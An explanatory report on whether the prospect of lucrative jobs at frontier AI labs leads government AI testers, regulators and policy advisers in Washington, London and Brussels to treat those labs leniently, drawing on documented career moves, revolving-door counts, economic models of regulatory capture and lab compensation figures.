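# Does the prospect of a job at a frontier AI lab soften officials' conduct in office?

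## AI officials, frontier labs and the record of moves between them

Officials who test, buy, regulate or advise on advanced AI can later take jobs at the companies they deal with, often for far more than a government pays. Critics argue that the prospect of such a job makes some officials more lenient with the companies while still in office.

In this report, an AI official is a minister, adviser, civil servant or government scientist whose work affects frontier labs. Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many AI officials work in a few offices in Washington, London and Brussels, and those offices differ considerably in their powers.

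### The offices and what they can decide

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is responsible for testing frontier models in the United States. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that under its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. Staff at such a body choose which dangers to test for, how long to keep trying to make a model misbehave, and how bluntly to report the results.

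Decisions that immediately affect the labs' business can come from higher up in the same department. In June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposed export controls on Anthropic that amounted to a licensing regime, and the company took down its Fable and Mythos models. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, CAISI's director, Chris Fall, was holding technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick discussed access to advanced models at the G7 summit. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had no direct responsibility for AI testing, yet he was the point of contact when Amazon raised concerns about safety at Anthropic. His role is a good reason to define AI officials as those whose work affects the labs, since a list of AI offices would leave him out.

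Two White House offices also matter. The Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president. Dean Ball, who worked there in 2025, told the newsletter Statecraft that it has no formal power and controls no budget. Its influence comes from drafting policy, and Ball was a main author of the AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 statement of AI policy. The Office of the National Cyber Director coordinates the government's defences against cyberattack, and by mid-2026 that work had drawn it into disputes about frontier models. Its director, Sean Cairncross, was by then at odds with Bessent over how involved the Treasury should be. In November he was leaving the post, according to *Sean Cairncross out as national cyber director* (Otto, 2026).

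Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in 2023, tests advanced models and publishes research on their risks but does not regulate them. Its parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, writes AI policy, prepares legislation and signs cooperation agreements with the labs. The European Union's AI Office has the strongest formal powers of all these bodies. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can act through that office to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

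These differences affect what softening would look like in each office. Softening means treating a company more leniently than the official would have if no job there were possible. At a testing body it might be an experiment that nobody ran, in the Commerce Department a licence granted a month early, and in Brussels a smaller fine. An unrun experiment, unlike a fine, usually leaves no public trace, so the offices with the least formal power may also be the hardest to check.

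### Past jobs, future jobs and lobbying

The revolving door is the movement of people between government posts and the industries those posts affect. People who object to it often have different harms in mind, and evidence for one harm gets quoted as evidence for another.

Some of the worry concerns past employment. An official who came from a lab may still have its outlook, friends there or shares in it. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the Commerce Department had picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct CAISI, then chose Fall instead while Burns was already in the process of joining. The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. Any revolving-door objection to Burns would have concerned his past jobs.

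Lobbying after departure is a separate matter from conduct in office. A former official takes contacts and inside knowledge to a new employer and uses them to influence old colleagues. Any harm comes after the official has left and requires no lapse in office, since even a scrupulously strict regulator can become a very effective lobbyist. Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) puts federal lobbying spending in the first half of 2026 at $3.53 million for Anthropic and $2.22 million for OpenAI, not counting outside firms. These figures are relevant to lobbying after departure, but they are not evidence about how anyone behaved in office.

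The future-employment incentive is an official's reason to act differently now because of a job they might get later. It doesn't require an offer or a conversation with a company, since a general expectation of ending up in the industry is enough. Lists of officials who moved to labs therefore can't reliably show whose conduct softened. They would omit an official who went easy on a lab in the hope of a job but never got an offer, and include one who joined a lab two years after leaving government without having considered it while in office.

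All three questions can arise about the same person. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, studying how to make AI systems do what people intend. He later became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, where his job was to design and conduct tests of frontier models, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*. In September 2026 he joined the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI. There is no public evidence that his testing was too lenient toward OpenAI. If it had been, one would still have to determine whether his old job or the prospect of a new one was responsible.

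### Moves on the record

Christiano's is also the only case with no gap between the government role and the lab appointment. When the OpenAI Foundation announced his appointment, it described him as a current senior adviser at CAISI and said he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) put the government role in the past tense, but the foundation's account is more first-hand, and a promise of recusal would make little sense if he had already left.

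The case is of limited use for two reasons. First, Christiano took a seat on a charity's board and on its safety and security committee, with a non-voting observer's place on the board of the company itself, rather than a staff job. Second, his recusal is unusually wide, covering every lab's models, but it applies only to decisions made after the appointment, and the softening claim is about his work before it.

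Ball joined OpenAI about eleven months after leaving the White House. Revolving Door Project's *Dean Ball* dates his White House service from April to August 2025, and Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) gives his starting date at OpenAI as 6 July 2026. He had worked on AI governance at the foundation, a think tank, and he kept a post there. At OpenAI he leads a new team that works on public policy proposals and the company's internal governance.

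The Next Web's *Ahead of its IPO, OpenAI hires Trump's AI-policy architect* (2026) raised the concern that Dean Ball, who helped write the government's AI plan, was joining a company that stood to benefit from it. The plan called for deregulation, pushed against state AI laws and promoted faster construction of data centres, all of which a lab would welcome. But Ball held views of this kind before he had any official power. Both he and OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required large developers to run safety tests and made them liable for harms. The governor vetoed it in 2024, the year before Ball entered the White House. Matching is when officials and employers find each other because they already agree, and from outside it can look just like softening. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* noted that Ball was also a frequent critic of the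 AI industry. Neither article described any contact about a job while he was in government.

Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in early February 2025, shortly after the change of administration. Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly* lists her as head of beneficial deployments at Anthropic, but her start date there is uncertain. Her move probably fits the worry most closely on paper, since she ran the body that tested Anthropic's models and oversaw the agreement that allowed the testing. But the agreement is poor evidence either way, because it gave the government access it had previously lacked, and OpenAI, which did not hire her, signed one too.

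Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, to its board in February 2026, five years after that term ended (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term*, 2026). Anthropic was founded only in 2021, the year he left office, so the prospect of a seat on its board can hardly have influenced his conduct in the White House. He would still count the same as Kelly in a tally of former officials at frontier labs.

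The length of the gap is therefore useful mainly when it is very long or zero. A very long gap can rule out the incentive, as it does for Liddell. No gap means that some discussion must have taken place while the official was still serving, which is why recusal matters in Christiano's case. A gap of eleven months settles little, because a company could wait that long for appearances, and an official could equally well spend the time at a think tank without knowing what would come next.

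Other moves were less closely tied to testing or AI policy. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it was taking on Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army, as a counsellor on national security. The former British prime minister Rishi Sunak became an adviser to Anthropic in 2025.

### Counting the moves

The best-known count comes from the Revolving Door Project, an American campaigning group that wants people with industry ties kept out of senior government posts. In its newsletter of 12 August 2026, the group counted 22 former Biden officials at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic, 9 at Meta and over 100 across the industry. For Palantir, a data-analysis company with large government contracts, the heading gives three but the text names two. The group is openly and often fiercely hostile to the companies, but its entries are checkable facts about who worked where.

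For *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), the Revolving Door Project searched for people who had worked in the executive branch under Biden and were now employees or board members of AI companies. It judged seniority from titles and duties, and checked careers against professional biographies and government records. Its definition of "AI company" includes cloud providers, chip makers, defence contractors, lobbying groups, consultancies with AI clients and venture capital firms that invest in AI start-ups. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 36 people, roughly a third of the total. The overall figure of 100 therefore greatly overstates the number of officials who went to frontier labs, even if Meta's nine are counted among them.

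The group's stated aim is to keep these people from returning to high-level posts in a future Democratic administration, and it complains that they help AI companies shore up their political power. The first concern is about past industry jobs and the second is about influence after leaving office, so neither concerns conduct in office. The tracker may serve both purposes well, but it has several gaps as evidence of softening in office. The largest is that its count has no denominator.

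Calculating the share of officials who move to a lab requires the number who could have gone, including those who stayed in government or left for a university, a law firm or a bank. The result depends heavily on that number. If the 36 people at OpenAI and Anthropic came from a pool of roughly 4,000, the number of political posts an American president fills, fewer than 1 in 100 made the move, and a lab job is a remote prospect that few officials would have reason to think about. If they all came from a pool of 200 officials who dealt closely with AI companies (a figure chosen only for illustration), the share would be 18 per cent, and a lab job would be an ordinary next step in a career and an incentive that most people in the office would know about.

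Adding names cannot close this gap, because a search that begins with people who now work at AI companies will never find officials who went elsewhere. The group finds it revealing that these officials chose AI companies when other jobs were available, but many of their colleagues may have taken those other jobs, so the argument needs a count of all the officials who left. AI companies were also growing fast in these years, and a growing industry hires a larger share of leavers from every occupation, whether or not they ever had any power over it.

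The same applies to the present administration. In June 2026, Axios reported several departures from White House AI policy roles. David Sacks had moved to a presidential advisory council, Sriram Krishnan was about to leave, and Thomas Lind planned to leave the cyber director's office. Lind was the front-office lead for policy there and had earlier held leadership posts at the National Security Agency, according to INSA's *Thomas Lind*. All three belong in the denominator wherever they went next, as does Cairncross, because counting only officials who end up at a lab would make the flow look stronger than it is.

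The officials who moved had held very different posts. OpenAI's 22 include Sasha Baker, who had served at the Defense Department and the National Security Council and now works on national security policy. They also include Morgan Dwyer and Benjamin Schwartz, from the Commerce Department office that handed out subsidies for chip manufacturing. Dwyer held a senior post, directing the construction of a $39 billion investment portfolio, but the money was for semiconductor plants, and an official who awards it has few chances to be lenient towards a company that writes AI models. By contrast, Joel Meyer, who went to Anthropic, had helped set up the Department of Homeland Security's first AI task force. One of the Palantir hires had held a more junior post, as a policy adviser in a departmental office. Assessing the softening claim requires knowing how many of these people made decisions that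 a frontier lab cared about, and the published totals do not separate them out.

An official's prospects of a job at a lab may also depend on party, and more so at some labs than at others. Varnham O'Regan reports in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that Anthropic's hiring of several former Biden staff aggravated people working on AI in the Trump administration. The company also almost hired a Republican for its top government relations job, then changed its mind. Liddell's appointment shows that Anthropic does not rule out Republicans, but the number of Democrats it hired after 2024 is a poor guide to what a serving Trump official could expect.

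Most of the people in the tracker did not choose when to leave. Political appointees leave with their president, and the Biden administration ended in January 2025. The Revolving Door Project itself accepts that the new administration's cuts to the civil service may have pushed out some career officials who had planned to stay. People who know about AI policy and lose their jobs will naturally look for work at AI companies. Tarun Chhabra went from Biden's National Security Council to Anthropic, and in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* he explained the company's support for export controls on advanced chips, a policy the Biden White House had also pursued. His move looks more like a way to continue his work at the next available place than a reward for leniency.

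Officials who were forced to leave may still have softened their conduct. Appointees know from their first day that the post will end, and an official who must find another job by a fixed date may think about future employers more than a civil servant with tenure does. A forced exit removes only one possible clue, the timing of the departure. Ball left seven months into a presidential term, and Christiano took his board seat while still an adviser, so the timing was at least partly their choice. For the Biden appointees, any evidence of softening would have to come from records of what they did in office, not from a list of their later employers.

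## Stating the argument so that it can be tested

The softening claim can be tested against records of what officials did only if it predicts something about those records. In its usual form it predicts very little, because a critic can read any decision a lab liked as a sign of softening and attribute any strict decision to an unusually honest official.

Jack Abramoff, a Washington lobbyist who served 43 months in prison for fraud and conspiracy, has described plainly how a job prospect might change conduct. Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* reprints a passage from Mark Leibovich's *This Town* (2013) on how Abramoff won over congressional staff. He or a colleague would casually suggest that a staff member join their firm after leaving Congress. From then on, Abramoff said, "we own them". By his account, the staff granted every request and thought up favours that the lobbyists would not have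 known to ask for.

Abramoff had reason to make his methods sound irresistible, and the passage gives no count of the people who heard the hint and did nothing about it. But his story contains every part that the argument needs. The staff wanted the job and believed that being helpful would get it for them. They had favours to give, Abramoff could see whether they gave them, and nothing held them back. For an AI official, the corresponding conditions are:

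1. A job at a frontier lab is worth more to the official than the alternatives.
2. The chance of an offer depends on how the official behaves in office.
3. The official has discretion, meaning real freedom to choose between a stricter and a more lenient course.
4. The lab can observe how the official used that discretion.
5. Nothing outweighs the gain, such as conscience, reputation or the hope of promotion in government.

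The argument fails for a given official if any one of these is false. Public discussion of the revolving door is mostly about pay, which bears only on whether the job is attractive. It leaves out most of the mechanism by which the prospect of a job would influence an official, and a claim about influence needs a mechanism. *A Regulator's Career Option* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) cites Heims and Moxon, who argued in 2024 that anyone alleging capture (the control of a regulator by the industry it regulates) must show how private influence changed a decision.

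Officials' beliefs matter here as much as the facts. Officials who think labs reward leniency may soften even if no lab has ever done so, and a lab's preference for lenient officials could not affect anyone's conduct if nobody in government had noticed it. Abramoff's hint worked because it changed what the staff believed about their chances of being hired.

### A simple model

Let s be how strict the official is, p(s) the chance of a lab offer at that level of strictness, and G the gain from the job, meaning its value over and above the official's next best option. The expected gain from choosing a lenient course over a strict one is then

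[p(lenient) − p(strict)] × G.

An official benefits on balance from softening only if being stricter lowers the chance of a job at a lab, and if the expected gain from improving that chance exceeds what the official loses in conscience, reputation and government career.

Suppose that G is $1.5 million and that softening one test report raises the chance of an offer from 20 to 22 per cent. The expected gain is 2 per cent of $1.5 million, or $30,000. If the chance is 20 per cent either way, the expected gain is zero, whatever the size of G. If the lab is looking for rigorous testers and a soft report cuts the chance to 18 per cent, the official loses an expected $30,000 by softening it.

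The 20 per cent drops out of the calculation. An office whose staff nearly all go on to labs may have no softening problem, provided that the labs take strict and lenient people alike, while an office that sends very few may have a serious one. Even with a proper denominator, a count of moves would measure how likely a lab job is, whereas the softening claim is about how much that likelihood changes with conduct.

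A change of two percentage points would also be nearly impossible to find in hiring records. A researcher would need about 6,500 lenient officials and 6,500 strict ones to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a hiring rate of 20 per cent from one of 22 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That is many more people than CAISI and AISI together have ever employed. A reputation built over several years might matter more than one report. If consistent leniency raised the chance of being hired from 20 to 30 per cent, the expected gain would be $150,000.

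The closest published version of this model is in *Conscientious regulation and post-regulatory employment restrictions* (Brezis and Weiss, 1997). The regulator in the model cares about income and, to a degree that varies from person to person, about the public's welfare, and becomes lenient only when the extra expected income outweighs the burden on the regulator's conscience. The paper also divides a former regulator's pay into what the person's work is worth to the company and a premium for past leniency, and only the premium is a reason to soften. Regulators learn things about an industry that make them more valuable there than elsewhere, so a lab could pay a former tester a very large salary for skill alone. A company will pay the premium only if leniency is worth more to it than the premium.

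Leniency could therefore bring an official better terms as well as a better chance of an offer. When the pay includes shares, a decision that raises the company's value also raises the value of the job, an effect that Charles-Cadogan's model allows for.

How much a tester loses by softening a result varies greatly between decisions. A tester who believes that a model could help someone make a biological weapon would presumably feel far too guilty about hiding the result for $30,000 to make up for it. A tester who is honestly torn between two descriptions of a minor result may lose almost nothing by choosing the milder one. If softening happens, it is most likely in close calls, so a study of only blatant failures could miss nearly all of it.

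A civil servant whose minister wants good relations with the labs may go easy on them to protect a government career, whether or not a lab job is possible. Evidence of lenient decisions alone therefore cannot show that the prospect of a lab job softened an official's conduct.

### Why a job can work better than a bribe

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire the regulation they live under, and that it operates mainly for their benefit. In return, an industry gives a political party votes and resources, including campaign contributions and jobs for party workers. Stigler guessed that leading legislators receive much of their reward outside politics, and thought this might explain why so many are lawyers. Everyone employs lawyers, so a company can send business to a congressman's law firm, whereas it would have to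 bribe a congressman who was a physician.

ProMarket (2021) interprets the theory as including rewards through "employment in the political afterlife", but Stigler wrote very little about regulators' own later jobs. He came closest in his conclusion, where he wrote that to get a different kind of transport commission, one would have to change its political support and "reward commissioners on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers". In the model, that means making p the same at every level of strictness.

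Stigler's article is a weak foundation for a claim about individual officials. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he hardly distinguished legislators from the officials who work under them, and that he neglected motives such as belief in an agency's mission. They also question his evidence. Stigler found that American states with longer rail journeys allowed heavier trucks, and inferred that railways had pressed for tight limits where trucks competed with them on short routes. But thinly populated states would have longer rail journeys anyway, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there. Similarly, a decision that suits a company is weak evidence of the company's influence, since the decision may also have been right.

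Fifty years later, De Chiara and Schwarz gave a more precise account of the job as a reward in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (2023, first circulated in 2021). They asked why a company would use jobs when it could pay bribes. In their model, a company repeatedly seeks permission to make a new product, and each time a different expert checks whether the product is dangerous. An expert who finds proof of danger can sometimes hide it, though hiding it itself leaves the expert somewhat worse off. The expert cannot invent proof. The expert then leaves the agency, and the company decides what salary to offer.

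If this happens only once, the scheme fails. By the time the expert looks for a job, the company already has its permission and has no reason to pay extra. The expert can foresee this, and so has no reason to hide anything. When the company expects to face many more experts, it has a reason to keep its unspoken promise, because the next expert can see how it treated the last one. If it once fails to reward a favourable report, later experts will report everything they find.

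What the company stands to lose if future experts stop cooperating therefore limits how much it can credibly promise. In De Chiara and Schwarz's example, a product is dangerous half the time and earns the company 20 units, and an expert can hide proof in one case out of five at a personal cost of 0.5. The scheme then becomes possible once the company values the next round's profit at more than about 23 per cent of this round's. A company that values it at 90 per cent could credibly promise a salary premium of about 2.8, more than five times the expert's cost of hiding the proof. The figures do not describe any real industry, but they show how strongly the result depends on patience and repeated contact.

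A company can build this kind of reputation through hiring, which is public, but not through bribes, which both sides have to keep secret. The company can always say, often truthfully, that it wanted the person's skills. A bribe also requires an agreement that a witness could report, whereas officials can see from their predecessors' later jobs that leniency is rewarded.

Labs and testing bodies meet some of the model's requirements, since a few companies release one AI system after another and the same offices test them. A reputation for rewarding leniency is harder to establish. Later officials can't infer from a hire that labs reward leniency unless they know the person hired was lenient, and the hires on record so far don't clearly show that. Colleagues in a small testing office would know much more than the public about who had been easy on which lab, so they might draw a lesson from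 a hire that outsiders could not.

### What AI officials can choose and what labs can see

AI officials often have plenty of discretion, but labs' ability to see how officials use it varies considerably. Discretion seems to matter elsewhere in government. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) found that American federal employees' efforts to keep their outside options open were concentrated in agencies with broad regulatory powers.

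Testers can also choose how to describe their results. "The safeguards resisted most attacks" and "testers broke the safeguards within a day" could both accurately describe the same experiment. If a lab discusses the findings with the testers before publication, it can compare them with the published report, which is all the public sees. The wording of reports is therefore a good place to look for softening, because the lab can notice leniency that almost no one else can. But several people usually work on a report, so the lab may not know who chose the milder wording.

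Skipping an experiment is a poor way to win a lab's favour, because the lab may never learn that someone decided not to run it. If the lab does notice that testers missed a flaw, it can't easily tell whether they were lenient or not very good. This would not matter in De Chiara and Schwarz's model, where the company never learns what an expert found and so rewards every favourable report, honest or not. All former experts are also equally useful to the company in that model. But a lab hiring someone to find flaws in its models has good reason to avoid a tester who overlooked an obvious one.

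Voluntary agreements give officials at least as much freedom, since no statute dictates how long testers should have with a model or what they may publish. The lab's negotiators also deal with the officials directly and see who pushes for what. Discretion and observability are therefore both about as strong here as they get. But terms that favor the lab also have an innocent explanation, which makes the claim harder to test. A lab can walk away from a voluntary agreement, so an official with no power to compel it may have to concede a good deal to get any access.

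Officials have less freedom when buying AI systems. For large purchases, American procurement law refers to contracting officers, evaluation boards and the heads of technical and financial evaluation teams, so several people usually share the decision. Losing bidders also have a strong reason to look for favouritism. An official working on such a purchase who hears from a bidder about a possible job must report the contact in writing, then either reject the job or withdraw from the procurement. A hint like Abramoff's would trigger this duty. An official could probably help a lab more easily at an earlier stage, by drafting requirements that only that lab's model can meet.

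Export controls give officials wide discretion and can affect a lab immediately, as they did Anthropic in June 2026. But a decision that takes a company's leading models off the market draws attention from Congress, the press and the rest of the cabinet, and the minister who makes it has much to gain or lose besides a future job at a lab. Lower-ranking staff face less scrutiny when they prepare licence conditions or decide which application to handle first. The company would notice a quick licence and might well know who had handled it.

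Rule drafting involves the most people and gives the weakest link between one official and one lab. A lenient rule helps every company it covers, so no single lab gets the full benefit, and outsiders seldom know who wrote a clause, though Ball's role in the AI Action Plan is known. But because there are few frontier labs, each gets a large share of the benefit and so has more reason to reward an official for it. The same lenient clause could also arise without any official wanting a job. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that well-organised technology companies shape the rules meant to constrain them because they gain a lot from doing so, while the losses are spread thinly across everyone else.

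### The forms softening can take

The crudest form of softening is an explicit bargain, in which a company promises a job in exchange for a decision. This is a matter for criminal investigators, who can look for messages and witnesses. Nothing in the public record of moves from government to frontier labs points to such a bargain. The softening claim could still be true without one, because the mechanism De Chiara and Schwarz describe doesn't require an agreement.

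An official may instead favour one likely employer without being asked. Researchers can look for this by comparing how the same official treated different companies. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) did so with credit analysts who went to work for firms they had rated. The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before leaving, but the researchers found no sign that they inflated other firms' ratings.

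Such a comparison needs care in AI, because an official can favour one lab by being strict. Stigler thought that any industry with enough political power would use the state to keep new competitors out. An expensive testing requirement might be a minor cost for a large lab but ruin a start-up, and refusing one lab an export licence could help its rivals. In the model, s therefore has to measure strictness towards a particular company, judged by what that company stands to lose, because simply counting tough rules would give the wrong answer.

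Officials who expect to join the industry but don't know which lab will hire them may be friendly to every lab. Comparing how they treat different labs would then not reveal the effect, because they would treat all the labs equally well. Researchers would need to compare these officials with colleagues who have the same duties but little prospect of a lab job, such as people close to retirement. They would also have to rule out the possibility that the officials had agreed with the labs all along, since that would make them look just as friendly.

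The least dramatic form is silence. An official who isn't seeking anyone's favour may still prefer not to make enemies in an industry with only a handful of large employers. Such an official would write a fair report when asked but wouldn't volunteer an awkward finding, press for a second round of tests or criticise a lab in public. In the model, p would be flat over most of the range of strictness and fall only when strictness became conspicuous.

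Silence may be the most plausible form of softened conduct among AI testers. A lab can reward leniency only if it notices it, but it can hardly miss a public attack. An official who believes that labs remember their critics therefore has a reason to keep quiet, even if labs never notice leniency. Silence is also the hardest form to find in the record.

### Forces that push the other way

Good relations between officials and companies can sometimes benefit the public. Salant (1995), in *Behind the Revolving Door*, studied utilities, which must decide whether to invest without knowing how later regulators will treat them. When managers and regulators serve fixed terms that end together, firms in his model have very little reason to invest. Staggered terms and a revolving door can give them more reason, because each side can respond to the other's past behavior. A lab deciding whether to hand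 an unreleased model to government testers faces a similar question of trust, and it may refuse unless relations are somewhat friendly.

The schooling hypothesis challenges the argument more directly. It holds that officials work harder and act more strictly because skill and rigour attract future employers. *The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) argues that the revolving door encourages credit analysts to give lenient ratings if banks hire them as a reward for favours, but to build and demonstrate expertise if banks hire them for it.

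*Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* (Che, 1995) gives two reasons why the prospect of an industry job might improve a regulator's work. The knowledge that makes someone attractive to the industry can also make them better at regulating it, and regulators can show companies what they know by regulating aggressively. Che even found that a government might benefit from tolerating some collusion, since it can lead regulators to monitor more closely, probably because an official must find a problem before they can gain anything by hiding it.

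Bar-Isaac and Shapiro (2011), in *Credit Ratings Accuracy and Analyst Incentives*, reached a similar result for analysts who might move to banks. In their model, ratings become more accurate as banks become more profitable. If the same were true of AI, the labs' enormous pay would make government testers more careful, contrary to the usual complaint about the size of G. But accuracy does not always improve in their model as analysts become more likely to leave. It can rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

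Bond and Glode (2014), in *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators*, note that Che, and Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, treat the chance of moving, p, as something the worker cannot affect. Skill can then be rewarded only through the value of the new job, so neither theory can settle whether a lab choosing between a strict official and a lenient one would pick the strict one.

The effect of a possible lab job on officials' conduct may depend on the type of job. A lab hiring someone to attack its own models needs a person who finds flaws, and a record of harsh, accurate reports is the best available evidence of that skill. A lab hiring for government relations may care more about goodwill and contacts, and a harsh record could count against the candidate. If so, the prospect of a lab job could make technical staff stricter and policy staff more lenient in the same office, and a study that averaged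 the two groups together might find no effect. Evidence from other industries bears on whether employers actually reward strictness.

Bond and Glode model who becomes a regulator and who leaves. Young regulators acquire skills, and those who become the most skilled switch to banking in mid-career. When banking booms, banks draw the best people out of regulation, the remaining regulators catch less, and misconduct rises, even though no regulator in the model goes easy on anyone. This is an important rival explanation for any weakness in AI testing, because the labs have been expanding rapidly and want many of the same people as testing bodies. A testing body that keeps losing its best staff will miss more flaws even if everyone there is scrupulous.

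Officials can also raise the value of their expertise by making rules complicated, because companies need people who understand the rules, and the people who wrote them understand them best. An official with this motive would want more regulation, including vague standards that take an insider to interpret. The motive would be private gain, as in softening, but the companies would end up with heavier obligations. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) found that senior American regulators who move between government and business manage more complex regulations than their colleagues. That fits the theory, but it would also happen if agencies gave their hardest rules to their most employable staff.

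Conduct of this kind is usually lawful. In *Legal Conflicts of Interest of the Revolving Door*, Brezis (2017) doubts that capture explains most of the revolving door and instead proposes a market in "bureaucratic capital", in which lawful conflicts of interest still distort the economy. So finding that AI officials had not softened their conduct would not show that the revolving door is harmless, because their job prospects might be affecting the rules in a different direction.

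Fear of blame can also outweigh the prospect of a job. If a regulator approves a product that then injures people, the public can see who was hurt and who approved it. If a regulator delays a safe product, the people who would have benefited may never know. This gives officials a reason to be cautious, and those considering a career in industry have another, since a lab would hardly want to hire someone publicly known for missing a disaster.

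*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a similar idea, using private companies that governments license to regulate AI developers. It compares paying these regulators a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch with paying them unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have detected. In the model, bounties work badly because developers adjust to how hard the regulators try, and regulators who deter unsafe behaviour have little left to catch. Paying by default and penalising misses gives regulators a lasting reason to invest in good tests.

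A government tester's position resembles that second scheme only loosely. Neither AISI nor CAISI ordinarily decides whether a model goes on sale, so most of the blame for a harmful release would fall on the lab. It would also be hard to show that the testers should have found the problem, because testing methods are new and a model can behave differently in use. The harm may also come to light years later, after the official has left. The risk of blame probably restrains AI testers less than it restrains officials who approve new drugs, and it should weigh most on officials who grant licences or choose systems for government use.

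Fear of blame doesn't always make officials strict, either. A vague report protects its author whether the model turns out to be dangerous or harmless, and a reader could easily mistake it for a favour to the lab. But the two motives predict different patterns. An official who is avoiding blame will hedge about every lab, and most when the stakes are high, with or without the prospect of a job in the industry. Softening to please a future employer should be greatest among officials with good prospects at a lab, and should always favour a likely employer.

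## Estimating what a lab job is worth to an official

An estimate of G, the gain from a lab job over an official's next best option, should compare what a lab would offer someone joining now with what the official earns in government or could earn in another job. News coverage of lab pay is a poor guide because its figures are usually pre-tax, describe people who joined years ago, and leave out what those people could have earned elsewhere.

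### What governments pay

American law caps most career civil servants' salaries at just under $200,000 and those of the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the career service, at about $230,000. Britain's AISI pays technical staff more than ordinary civil servants by adding a "technical talent allowance" to their base salary as part of their normal pay. Its adverts for research posts in 2025 offered totals of roughly £65,000 to £145,000. The EU's AI Office has hired technical specialists as contract staff in function group IV, where basic pay ranges from around €4,000 to €8,000 a month. They pay tax to the Union instead of national income tax, and many who move to Brussels also get an allowance.

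Pensions slightly narrow the pay gap with the labs. AISI contributes 28.97 per cent of an employee's base salary to their pension, but nothing on the allowance. If the allowance made up half of a £140,000 package, the contribution would be about £20,000, or 14 per cent of total pay.

### What labs pay

Lab job adverts generally list a salary range and mention equity without giving its value, though equity may be the larger part of the offer. Company accounts give a rough idea of total pay. Anthropic spent $3.152 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, gave a monthly figure that implies at least $1.2 million per employee per year. Personnel expenses normally include benefits, payroll taxes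 and an accounting charge for shares, so the average salary is much lower. The $1.2 million figure also averages sought-after researchers with all other staff.

A much bigger figure came from Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, in November 2026. At the offer price of $83, employees held an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each, according to Fore (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*. This average reveals little about any one person, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) explains, because the company's prospectus gives only totals for the whole staff. The average also ignores tax and the cost of exercising options.

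Options over 1.77 billion shares made up 63 per cent of the total. A share option lets an employee buy a share at a price fixed when the company grants it, and Anthropic's options had an average exercise price of $2.91. An employee with options to buy $1 million worth of shares at that price would have made about $27.5 million at the offer price of $83. An official who leaves government now cannot get the same deal. Someone who joined at the IPO and received $1 million of shares at $83 would make $27.5 million only if the share price rose more than 27-fold, which would value Anthropic at over $41 trillion. The biggest fortunes therefore went to early employees. By the estimate Fore cites, at least 400 of them held stakes worth $100 million or more.

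Officials may still believe that they can. An official who values a lab job at $44 million would think that raising the chance of an offer by two percentage points was worth $880,000. Headlines about average wealth could therefore strengthen the future-employment incentive even if no lab offered officials more.

OpenAI has not published comparable figures. In June 2026 it filed for a possible share offering, but the filing was confidential and the company had not decided when to list (Wehner 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*).

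### Equity grants and what a listing changes

New employees at large technology companies usually receive restricted stock units, which are promises to hand over shares once the employee has worked for long enough. The shares commonly vest, or are handed over, across four years, often with none in the first year and regular instalments afterwards. An employee who leaves after two years usually keeps about half the grant. At the time of its IPO, Anthropic had promised 1.03 billion shares through restricted stock units that had not yet vested.

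Before a company lists on a stock exchange, its shares are hard to sell and their value is uncertain. Investors set a price when they put in new money, perhaps once or twice a year, and staff can sell only when the company arranges it. After a listing, the shares have a market price every trading day and employees can sell their vested shares. A cautious official with a mortgage might find the same grant considerably more attractive then.

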